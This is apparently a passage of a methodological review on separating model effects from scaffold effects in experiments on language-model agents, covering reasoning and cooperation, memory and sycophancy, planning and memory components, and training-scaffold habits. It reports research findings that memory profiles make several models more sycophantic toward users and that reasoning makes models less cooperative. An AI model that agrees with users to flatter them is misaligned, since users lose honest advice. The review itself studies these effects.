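Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, made both kinds of comparison. Their main test was a four-player public goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to a shared pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player who gives 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so a player ends with more by keeping the points, whatever the others do. Yet each player ends with 200 points if all four give, compared with 100 if all four keep.

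When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o answer directly, it chose to give in 96 of 100 trials. They then had it break the decision into sub-problems and work through them before choosing. The rate of giving fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with 15 steps. In another test, GPT-4o made a decision, reassessed it and decided again, which reduced giving by 57.7%. The model was the same throughout, so the reasoning procedure caused the drops.

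It is less clear whether the amount of reasoning caused this. GPT-4o wrote the sub-problems itself, and in one published example the fifth was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Once that instruction is in the prompt, keeping the points is the obvious answer. A useful control would have the model work through the same number of steps with no mention of self-interest.

Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of ready-made systems, and only one of these pairs shares its weights.

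**Trials in which the model gave to the pot, out of 100**

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Same weights? | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o with 15 prompted steps | Yes | 96 to 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | Yes | 99 to 93 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | No | 96 to 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 100 to 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | No | 23 to 0 |

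Li and Shirado interpret all of these drops as effects of reasoning. But the developers of o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 also trained those models differently, which could make them less cooperative even when they answer without reasoning first. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was compared with and without built-in thinking on the same weights, and its drop of six trials is near the limit of what 100 trials can distinguish from chance. Thinking did reduce the average share Claude gave away in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with a partner who has no say, from 41% to 32%.

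The two comparisons with fixed weights suggest that reasoning matters far more in GPT-4o than in Claude, but they differ in method as well as model. GPT-4o followed 15 prompted steps, while Claude used a reasoning mode that Anthropic had trained into it. Giving Claude the same 15 steps would show whether the model or the method accounts for the difference.

In a ten-round version of the game, GPT-4o cooperated less and less when some of the other players were o1. Its weights stayed the same, and only the other players' choices could have caused the decline. An experimenter who compares scaffolds therefore also has to keep the other participants fixed, including any language model that plays the user.

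### Memory and sycophancy

A model's memory of its user may make it more inclined to agree with that user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this using conversations from 38 students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models an advice test based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A judge model recorded whether each reply found any fault with the user. Each model answered with no context, with a participant's full conversation history, with a short memory profile of the participant, and with a synthetic conversation.

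Compared with no context, the memory profile raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement did not change significantly with the profile but rose by 25% with the full history. GPT-5.1's agreement did not change significantly with either.

The synthetic conversations, which test the effect of putting any long text before the question, raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than half of Llama's 25% rise may therefore have nothing to do with the user, whereas most of Gemini's rise seems to depend on the profile's contents. A study that compared only memory with no memory would have attributed the whole rise in both models to personal information.

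Each comparison uses the same model throughout, so the weights stay fixed. But GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the chatbot's half of every real conversation, and the other four models received its replies as if they were their own. If GPT-4.1 Mini had been agreeable for two weeks, the other models may have continued in its style. In a real product, the history would contain the model's own earlier replies, and the effect could be larger or smaller.

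Participants also rated, on a four-point scale, how far political explanations leaned towards their own views. Context mattered only when the model could work out a participant's politics from the conversations, and ratings were then roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points higher than when it could not. Participants judged GPT-4.1 Mini's understanding of their politics to be somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. An average over all participants would have mixed people whose conversations revealed their politics with people whose conversations did not. The comparison between these groups is informative but not randomised, so people who reveal their politics to a chatbot may differ in other ways from those who don't.

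### Was the memory read, and was the plan followed?

Psychologists call such evidence a *manipulation check*, a measurement that shows whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change. A memory store cannot change an agent's behaviour if the agent never saves anything, and a plan that the agent ignores only adds text to the prompt. Without a check, researchers cannot tell whether memory has no effect on the model or the model never used its memory.

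Khanal and colleagues compared ten models in two scaffolds. The baseline was ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The other added a scratchpad, which lets the model save a note at any step and copies all saved notes into every later prompt. The models attempted 396 tasks three times in each scaffold. The researchers report that, on tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the scratchpad hurt six models, left four about the same and helped none. They measured the share of the work completed, so this is a finding about performance.

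Of the six models classed as hurt, four had clear drops on a scale from 0 to 1: Kimi K2.5 (0.14), Mistral Small 3.2 (0.13), Qwen3 30B (0.08) and Mistral Nemo (0.06). The other two, GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B, are borderline. The researchers treat changes within 0.03 as neutral, and both models have a printed drop of exactly 0.03. DeepSeek V3 has the same printed drop but is classed as neutral, presumably because of rounding. Changes of host are unlikely to explain the pattern, because Mistral Small 3.2 ran on a single host and its drop was almost as large as Kimi K2.5's.

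The comparison gives scores but not the number of notes each model saved. The four unaffected models may have kept harmless notes, or they may have saved none and effectively run in ReAct with one extra tool. Some runs with memory may also have ended early, regardless of what the notes contained, because the scaffold stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens and notes were repeated in every prompt. Counting saved notes and stopped runs would help to separate these explanations. To test whether an agent uses the content of its notes, an experimenter could swap in notes from an unrelated task and check whether the behaviour changes.

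Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, recorded more of what their agents did. They added components one at a time to mini-swe-agent, the scaffold with a single command-line tool, and ran two models on 200 tasks that each require writing a whole program. Their planning component is a to-do list that the model writes and updates. The scaffold copies the list into the prompt and reminds the model if it has not updated it for several rounds.

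**Average change per task after adding one component to mini-swe-agent**

| Component | Model | Steps | Tool calls | Text written by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To-do list | Qwen3.7-Max | −2% | 0% | +40% |
| To-do list | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −1% | +1% | +1% |
| Context compression | Qwen3.7-Max | −41% | −40% | −43% |
| Context compression | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −62% | −69% | −63% |

The to-do list hardly changed how much either agent did, and it raised both agents' scores slightly. Qwen3.7-Max wrote 40% more text, so it evidently used the list in some way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote almost the same amount, which suggests it rarely used the list or kept it very short. Counting the list updates would settle this. Comparing the order of the items with the order of the agent's actions would show whether the list guided the work.

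Context compression, which shortens the record that the model receives, had a much larger effect. With it, both agents ended their runs far sooner, and their scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Someone who saw only the compressed runs might conclude that the models were hasty. The component first moves long tool outputs to a file and leaves a short preview, then trims the history, and finally has a model summarise the history if it is still over the limit. Hu and colleagues set that limit at 350,000 tokens. Without compression, the average prompt held only about 38,000 tokens for Qwen3.7-Max and 71,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the summaries may seldom have run unless the models asked for them. The previews are a more likely cause of the shorter runs and lower scores, which the researchers could check because the component logs its interventions.

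### Five components in 32 combinations

Hu and colleagues tested each component alone and then all of them together. That design cannot show which components depend on each other. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran every combination of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is either present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 scaffolds for one model. Adding a component doubles that number, so some experimenters run only a planned fraction of the combinations.

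The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. The outcome was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one. F1 measures accuracy, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about tendencies, but it does show how the effects of components combine when the weights stay the same.

Each component in this study is a paragraph in the prompt. The planning component is a 295-character instruction to plan before each action, and the memory component is an instruction to keep track of what the model has found. Hu and colleagues' planning component is a tool with a stored list, and one of Starace's scaffolds makes the model write a complete plan before it gets any tools. A result about "planning" from one of these studies may therefore not apply to the others.

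Each component's main effect can be calculated from Liu's published scores. The 16 combinations with planning average 0.107 and the 16 without it average 0.140, so planning lowered the average score by 0.033. The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection can be calculated from the same scores. Each figure below is an average over the eight combinations of the other three components.

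**Average F1 on HotpotQA**

| | No reflection | Reflection | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No structured reasoning | 0.122 | 0.113 | −0.009 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.119 | 0.140 | +0.022 |

Reflection slightly lowers the score on its own but raises it when combined with structured reasoning. This interaction, +0.031, was the largest positive one among the ten pairs. The largest negative one, between tool use and memory, was −0.019. Liu fitted one regression without interactions and another with all ten. The one without interactions better predicted combinations left out of the fit, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.87 against 0.75, so the data give little support for an interaction between any particular pair.

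The simpler regression does well mostly because of one component, tool use. Scores average 0.204 with tool use and 0.043 without it, and that difference accounts for about 86% of the variation among the 32 scores. But the tool-use paragraph also contains the command for submitting an answer, so without that paragraph the model had no proper way to answer. Liu acknowledges that the main effect of tools is therefore partly the effect of being able to answer at all.

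Liu also reports a three-way interaction among tool use (T), structured reasoning (S) and reflection (R). It measures how much the interaction between S and R changes when tools are added:

$$(f_{TSR} - f_{TS} - f_{TR} + f_T) - (f_{SR} - f_S - f_R + f_\varnothing)$$

Each $f$ is the score with the listed components and no others. With the published scores, the first bracket is 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = 0.126 and the second is 0.054 − 0.099 − 0.050 + 0.047 = −0.048. The difference is 0.174. Liu reports it as +0.175, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352. Adding either structured reasoning or reflection to tools alone lowers the score, but adding both nearly restores it.

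Liu calls this finding exploratory, and the other scores give further reason for caution. The formula uses only combinations without planning or memory. The same calculation gives 0.163 with planning, −0.003 with memory and 0.057 with both. All eight scores also come from a single random seed. Liu repeated the four combinations with tools over ten seeds, and using those averages reduces the first bracket from 0.126 to 0.045. Tool use alone and the three components together had both scored about 0.05 higher with the original seed than on average. Finding a three-way interaction in a behaviour will need many more runs than this.

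The measured effect of a component also depends partly on its wording. Liu rewrote the component paragraphs in three ways with the same meaning and ranked six combinations under each version. Tool use alone beat all five components together every time, but the rankings correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49. A study of behaviour should therefore test more than one phrasing.

Adding a component also makes the prompt longer, and length alone could change behaviour. As a control, Liu replaced components with meaningless text of the same length, and the score fell from 0.198 to 0.031. Scores without tool use were about as low, so the padding seems to have replaced the tool instructions too. An experimenter could isolate the effect of length by keeping the tool instructions and replacing only the other component with padding.

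### Replacing the whole scaffold

Starace *pre-registered* his study of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, by publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, planner-actor-rater, one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts and a third reviews progress. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. Each configuration attempted every question three times.

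**Averages over five models on the harder questions (Level 2)**

| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls per attempt | 22.0 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Tokens written | 4,800 | 3,100 | 2,900 |
| Recovery after a tool error | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Every model made fewer tool calls in planner-then-executor than in ReAct, but planning may not be the reason, because the scaffolds also had different tools. The pre-registration specified identical tools, yet ReAct kept a web browser while the other two scaffolds had web search, and a browser may need several calls to find what one search returns. Comparing the two planning scaffolds is cleaner because they had the same tools, and the difference between them is 8.8 calls against 6.4.

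Because of a fault in Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 4.7 completed only about 80% of its Level 2 attempts in the two planning scaffolds. The averages include attempts that stopped early, which may have lowered the number of tool calls. These attempts cannot explain the whole pattern, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 completed every attempt and still made fewer calls in planner-then-executor.

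The recovery rate is the share of attempts with at least one tool error that still ended in a correct answer. It does not measure persistence directly because it rises with accuracy, and several models were less accurate in ReAct on these questions. It also depends on which attempts contain errors. If a scaffold prevents easy errors, only hard ones remain, and the recovery rate can fall even if the agent handles every error as well as before. To measure persistence, a scorer could record whether the agent's next step after an error is to repeat the call, try something else or stop. On the easier questions, the advantage of the planning scaffolds disappeared, and four of the 15 configurations had no errors to recover from.

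*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking change in behaviour on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent runs the code behind a scientific paper and answers questions about the results. When the answer appears in a figure, the agent can look at the image or take the value from the program's text output. Claude Opus 4.5 got its answer from an image in 3% of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and in 62% of runs in CORE-Agent. With 39 tasks, that is about 1 and 24 runs respectively. Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 31% in CORE-Agent.

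Both Claude models had thinking on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold was not the only change. Opus 4.5 might look at more images in CORE-Agent because it reasons less about the alternatives. That probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because GPT-5.4 had reasoning on in both of its scaffolds and its rate still rose from 1% in Codex CLI to 56% in CORE-Agent. Something in CORE-Agent evidently makes agents more likely to look at images, whichever model it runs.

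In Nadgir and colleagues' logs, agents in CORE-Agent often turned to an image after abandoning the paper's original code. About half of those answers were correct, compared with 93% when the code had run cleanly first. This habit may therefore come from how CORE-Agent handles failed code rather than how it handles images. It could also come from the prompt or the available tools, and replacing the whole scaffold changes all of these at once. Changing them one at a time within CORE-Agent, with thinking held constant, would show which matters.

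## What is learned by keeping the scaffold fixed and changing the model?

Running several models in one scaffold measures the simple effect of the model in that scaffold. This design looks safer than changing the scaffold, because anyone can copy code exactly and every model gets the same instructions, tools and limits.

The same scaffold can suit one model better than another. Developers write a scaffold's prompts while testing them on particular models, and models differ in the tool-call formats they have learned. Many developers also train their models inside particular scaffolds. A behaviour that a scaffold once imposed may therefore have been trained into the model, and researchers who change only the model will attribute that behaviour to the model itself.

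### Identical code, unequal conditions

A developer whose test model asks too many questions may add "do not ask unnecessary questions" to the scaffold's prompt. The same line may stop a model that rarely asks questions from asking any, making it look reckless in this scaffold.

Tool-call formats can cause more drastic failures. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, built software that intercepts a scaffold's requests to its usual model and translates them for another, so the scaffold stays unchanged. They tested open coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B has a published score of 52.6% in OpenHands but solved only 8.4% in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not read its tool calls. Most of its OpenCode runs contained no action the scaffold could execute. Anyone counting tests, edits or questions in those runs would find almost none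 and might conclude the model is passive.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found a subtler case in the records of 66 configurations. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs for this reason, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was resending an edit request that lacked the text to write. In one task, Kimi had finished its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it after four such requests. The same design passed in two other scaffolds, PI and openJiuwen. Measuring persistence in OpenHands alone would make it look as if Kimi gave up.

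PI has a different weak point, since it sets no default time limit on shell commands. Across all the models, 34 runs in PI got stuck in a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most of the commands it runs in PI.

The software that connects a model to a scaffold may also differ between models. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), Claude Code reached Claude Opus 5.5 directly but other companies' models through a compatibility layer. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so connecting software can affect scores a great deal. Even when two models are both set to "high" reasoning effort, they may do different amounts of reasoning.

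### Habits learned in the training scaffold

A small controlled experiment shows how a scaffold can leave its mark on the weights. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, consider training that rewards a model for success and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. They prove that if such training reaches the optimum, the model's preference between actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ satisfies

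$$\tau \log \frac{\Pi(a \mid s)}{\Pi(b \mid s)} = F(s,a) - F(s,b), \qquad F(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the trained model's probability for an action, $Q$ is the action's long-term value in the training scaffold, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before training, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a scaffold runs the tests automatically after every edit. The model gains little by running them itself, so training there should make it less likely to do so. If an experimenter then moves the model to a scaffold without automatic tests, it may look careless because of the scaffold it was trained in.

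Real training does not reach the optimum, so Mu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on simple web tasks separately in each of six scaffolds, then ran each version in all six. In each scaffold, the version trained there had the action preferences closest to that scaffold's optimum.

They also took one trained version and reversed the order of the fields in its observations, such as the task instruction and the page state. The contents, available actions, rewards and best choice in every state stayed the same, but the model's most probable action changed in 52% of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Showing the action menu as a list had almost no effect on the success rate (86.0%).

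Mu and colleagues divide a model's expected return $J$, its reward less the penalty for departing from its original behaviour, into two parts:

$$J = C - M.$$

The ceiling $C$ is the best return that any model could achieve in the scaffold, and the mismatch $M$ is the return a particular model loses by choosing differently from the optimum. Reversing the fields left $C$ at 0.438 but raised $M$ from 0.015 to 0.484. The model tested had only about two billion parameters and chose from a printed menu, so the size of the drop may not carry over to large models that have seen many scaffolds. If two models come from the same original model and run in the same scaffold, $C$ is the same for both, so the difference in their returns is $J_A - J_B = M_B - M_A$. Comparing them measures how well each fits that scaffold, and training in the scaffold is one way to get a good fit.

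Thangarajah and colleagues report results for larger models. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, which was fine-tuned on runs recorded in OpenHands, solved 49.7% of the issues in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a loss of about 29 percentage points. The model it was fine-tuned from also did worse in mini-swe-agent, falling about 11 points, from 25.2% to 14.0%. That leaves about 18 points of the loss to attribute to fine-tuning, although other researchers cite all 29 as the effect of leaving the training scaffold.

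Subtracting the original model's score in each scaffold gives the same correction for all four fine-tuned models.

**Gain in issues solved over the original model, in percentage points**

| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| SERA-32B | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |
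| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models depend on the conventions of their training scaffold. The Nebius model fits this conclusion well, but SWE-Lego, which also learned from OpenHands runs, gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, and its one loss came from tool calls that OpenCode could not read. Nex-N1 learned from a mixture of formats and still gained little in two of the scaffolds. Differences in set-up may also account for part of the gaps between OpenHands and the other three scaffolds, because the researchers ran those three themselves but used published OpenHands scores for all four fine-tuned models.

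They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs recorded in Claude Code, each with a plan followed by its execution. Without a planning step at test time, this raised the model's score by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Some of the gain transferred to the other two scaffolds, as the researchers emphasise, but most of it did not.

A developer can train a model in several scaffolds to reduce this dependence. In its report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) claims that the model's abilities "transfer well across scaffold families" and gives the model's scores in eight configurations.

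**DeepSeek's own scores for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (%)**

| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mini-swe-agent | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| PI | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The model's scores vary by less than nine points across the eight configurations on either benchmark, but this is a weak test of transfer because DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning in six of them: Claude Code, OpenCode, PI and all three modes of its own harness. Only Codex and mini-swe-agent may have been new to the model. One of these had the highest score on DeepSWE and the other had nearly the lowest, while OpenCode came last even though it was used in training. Testing the model from before this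 training in the same eight configurations would show how much of the variation comes from the model's fit with particular scaffolds and how much from the quality of the scaffolds.

### Do native pairings keep an advantage?

A *native pairing* is a model run in the scaffold its developer built or trained it with, such as Claude in Claude Code or GPT in Codex. Li and colleagues compared these two pairings with the same models in four other scaffolds (OpenHands, PI, openJiuwen and DeepSeek Harness) on three benchmarks of computer and command-line work. The averages in the last column come from their published scores.

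**Scores of native pairings and of the same models elsewhere (0–100)**

| Benchmark | Native pairing | Native score | Best of the other four | Average of the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TUA-Bench | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 68.9 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| ALE-CLI | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 54.3 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 49.2 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
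| TUA-Bench | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63.7 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| ALE-CLI | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 56.3 | 58.5 | 54.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 55.6 | 60.3 | 54.0 |

Li and colleagues compare each native score with the best alternative, and the native pairing wins only two of the six comparisons. This comparison is reasonable for someone choosing a scaffold, but it is too harsh a test of whether native training helps, since the best of four scores is likely to include some luck. Claude scores 5 to 8 points higher in Claude Code than its average in the alternatives, while GPT does about as well in Codex as its average elsewhere.

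Li and colleagues ran only Claude in Claude Code, so Claude's gain could still mean that Claude Code is a good scaffold for any model. Liu and Han also ran three models from other companies in it. On a large set of SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-swe-agent, while the other three models scored 0.5 points lower on average. That suggests a native advantage of about 2.5 points, but the differences among the four models were not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

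Li and colleagues cite a training result that suggests the same thing. A system called Polar trained one model by reinforcement learning inside several unmodified scaffolds. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer. Earlier training may have already fitted the model to Qwen Code, or it may have had less room to improve there.

All these results concern task success, not behavioural tendencies, but they show that a fixed scaffold can favour one model. This may also affect behaviour. For example, an agent that struggles with its tools might ask for more help.

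### Three ways to deal with the problem

One option is to use a minimal scaffold that no developer has used to train a model. This estimates how models differ when they have had no practice with the scaffold and get little help from it. Such a scaffold is hard to find. Developers have a reason to train with mini-swe-agent, for example, because it is public and DeepSWE uses it for official scoring. An experimenter could write a new scaffold and keep it private until the runs are finished, but the experiment with reversed fields suggests that an unfamiliar layout may disrupt some models more than others. A minimal scaffold also favours models with particular habits, as PI does with models that set their own time limits.

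The experimenter can also adapt the scaffold to each model by a fixed rule, such as giving each model the edit format its developer recommends or allowing the same number of trial runs for revising each model's prompt. This estimates the combined effect of the model and the changes made for it, which is useful to a team that would tune its scaffold anyway. The experimenter should set the rule in advance, because otherwise a favoured model may get more attention. The rule also must not change any instruction about the behaviour under study. If only one model's revised prompt says to ask when unsure, a difference in how often the models ask questions no longer comes from the model alone.

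Mu and colleagues adapted the model more thoroughly by training it further in its new scaffold. This scaffold, which allowed two clicks in one decision, at first lowered the model's success rate. After the further training, the model did better than a version given the same amount of extra training in the old scaffold. Doing this for every model would show how each could behave after training in a scaffold, rather than how it behaves there now.

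The remaining option is to run every model in several scaffolds. This doesn't make any one scaffold fair, but it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of scaffold. On the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. An experiment that used only one of these scaffolds would have shown only one of these results. With one scored attempt at each task, Claude's five-task lead could be chance, but GPT's 19-task lead is much harder to dismiss.

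A crossed experiment also gives the model's main effect, averaged across scaffolds, but that average depends on which scaffolds the experimenter includes. If one developer trained its model in most of them, that model keeps its advantage in the average. Crossing is usually the best choice for a question about tendencies, because it shows whether the model's effect depends on the scaffold, which the other two options can hide. Ideally, the experiment includes a scaffold unfamiliar to the models.

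### Habits that differ in a shared scaffold

Models behave differently in the same scaffold, even in routine matters such as how they change a file. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 coding runs by 117 models. They used a rule-based program to sort each action by what it did, such as searching, editing or testing, so that they could compare scaffolds with different tools.

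**How each agent edited files (% of recognised edits)**

| Model | Scaffold | Scaffold's edit tool | Shell redirection | Python script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-agent-like | 37.0 | 24.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-agent-like | 0.5 | 14.9 | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 92.4 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 30.9 | 7.1 | 54.6 |

The first two rows share a scaffold modelled on SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 almost never used the scaffold's edit tool and usually changed files with a short Python script instead. The difference in reasoning effort, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus, does not explain this, because GPT-5.5 still used Python for 72.7% of its edits at the highest setting. The number of actions is a less reliable sign of the model because it varies with reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 took 24.2 actions per run at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest, compared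 with 42.8 for Opus at high effort.

GPT-5.5 also kept much of its Python habit in Codex. Its training may have included scaffolds where scripts worked well, or the habit may have come from ordinary code in its training data. A shared scaffold can show that a habit is in the weights, but not how it got there. A habit may also belong to one model version rather than a whole family. In the SWE-agent-like scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 used `sed -n`, which prints selected lines, for 6.9% of its file reads, whereas Opus 4.7 used it for 58.8%.

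Badertdinov and Golubev also looked for behavioural differences between models with similar scores. They compared 60 pairs of configurations that shared a scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 pairs, the configurations differed detectably on at least three of six measures, which included the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring and the number of tests. When they split repeated runs of one configuration into two halves, the halves differed that much in only 0.78% of comparisons. Chance variation between runs therefore cannot explain the pattern, although differences in reasoning effort may contribute to it in some pairs.

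The action labels are imperfect. The researchers compared their program's labels for 500 actions with the consensus of six language models. The labels matched in 82.4% of cases for the kind of action, but in only 68.8% for the kind of file change. Errors of this size are unlikely to produce the gap between 0.5% and 37.0%, but they could matter for smaller differences.

### Recognising a model by its actions

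If models keep distinct habits in a shared scaffold, it should be possible to tell from a record of actions which model produced it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, developed such a test to catch providers that secretly substitute one model for another. They ran 24 models in OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent on three small coding tasks, each in two versions:

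- In the verification task, the agent fixes a bug. One version tells it to run the tests before finishing, and the other leaves this to the agent.
- In the recovery task, one version makes the first test command fail with a temporary error. The researchers record whether the agent retries, investigates the error or changes the code.
- In the conflict task, one version includes an outdated test that contradicts the user's instructions, and the researchers record which of the two the agent follows.

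Wang and colleagues treat the six runs as one sample and describe it with 272 features, such as whether the agent runs a check after its last edit. They collected 15 samples of each model in each scaffold as references and another 15 for testing. Their program identified the right model for 91.39% to 98.89% of the test samples, depending on the scaffold, compared with about 4% for guessing. When they added models from the same families that had no reference samples, the program distinguished known from unknown models with a balanced accuracy of about 80%.

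Within each scaffold, the models evidently leave different traces. Some of the features come from what the agent writes about its work, so the traces include more than actions. The reference and test samples also came from the same online services, so any consistent quirk of a service could help identify its model.

High accuracy shows that differences exist but not how large they are, because many small differences can add up to a reliable identification. Suppose two models differ by $d$ standard deviations on each of $k$ independent, normally distributed features. The best possible test then names the right model with probability

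$$\Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{k}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. With $d = 0.25$, a single feature gives the right answer 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, while 272 features give it 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so 272 of them carry less information than this, but the principle holds. No single habit has to differ much.

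Badertdinov and Golubev described each of 111 configurations by a profile of four numbers, such as the share of actions spent exploring, and tried to match its profile on one half of the code repositories with its profile on the other half. A configuration's two profiles had an average similarity of 0.971 (the maximum is 1), while the closest profile of any other configuration averaged 0.966. Matching still identified the right configuration 62.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. With eight numbers instead of four, and only the 107 configurations in the SWE-agent-like scaffold, it was correct 85.5% of the time. Part of this success may come from differences in which tasks each configuration attempted.

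Being able to identify the model also does not show whether it matters more than the scaffold. Wang and colleagues fitted separate references for each scaffold, so a model could have one recognisable set of habits in OpenCode and a very different set in OpenHands. To measure how much the model matters, an experimenter has to choose a behaviour and compare the change from swapping models with the changes from swapping scaffolds and from rerunning the same configuration.

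Liu and Han compared the files that agents edited on 45 difficult tasks. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of files that both edited, divided by the number that either edited. The average overlap was 0.80 when they repeated the same configuration, 0.79 when they changed the scaffold and 0.74 when they changed the model. Only changing the model had a detectable effect, and it was small, perhaps because the bug largely determines which files need editing.

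## What does it mean when a scaffold changes one model and not another?

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds and measured how often each configuration followed banking conduct rules in 156 cases. The scaffold significantly affected the results for qwen3.8-flash-next (p < 0.001) and deepseek-v4-flash (p = 0.003), but had no detectable effect for deepseek-v4.1-flash (p = 0.92).

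To show that a scaffold affects compliance differently in different models, an experiment has to test whether the scaffold's effect is the same in every model. Separate tests on each model cannot show this, because each one compares a model only with itself. An effect can reach significance in one model and narrowly miss it in another even when the two effects are almost the same size. In the banking experiment, the test across models gave p = 0.07, which the researchers call suggestive rather than conclusive.

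### The interaction as a term in a regression

A regression can test for an interaction with one extra term. Take the invented table of clarifying questions from the first section, where scaffold Y raises model A's rate from 20% to 30% and model B's from 40% to 70%. Let $M$ be 0 for model A and 1 for model B, and let $S$ be 0 for scaffold X and 1 for scaffold Y. The regression is

$$y = b_0 + b_1 M + b_2 S + b_3 MS + e,$$

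and the table gives $b_0 = 20$, $b_1 = 20$, $b_2 = 10$ and $b_3 = 20$. The product $MS$ equals 1 only when B runs in Y, so $b_3$ is what this pairing adds beyond the two separate changes. Statistical software often labels $b_1$ and $b_2$ as main effects. With this coding they are simple effects: $b_2 = 10$ is the effect of scaffold Y on model A alone.

With more than two models or scaffolds, the regression needs one product term for each pairing of a non-baseline model with a non-baseline scaffold. Four models and five scaffolds need 3 × 4 = 12 terms, and the banking researchers tested jointly whether all 12 were zero.

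Other researchers write the interaction as a deviation from an average. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, uses the form

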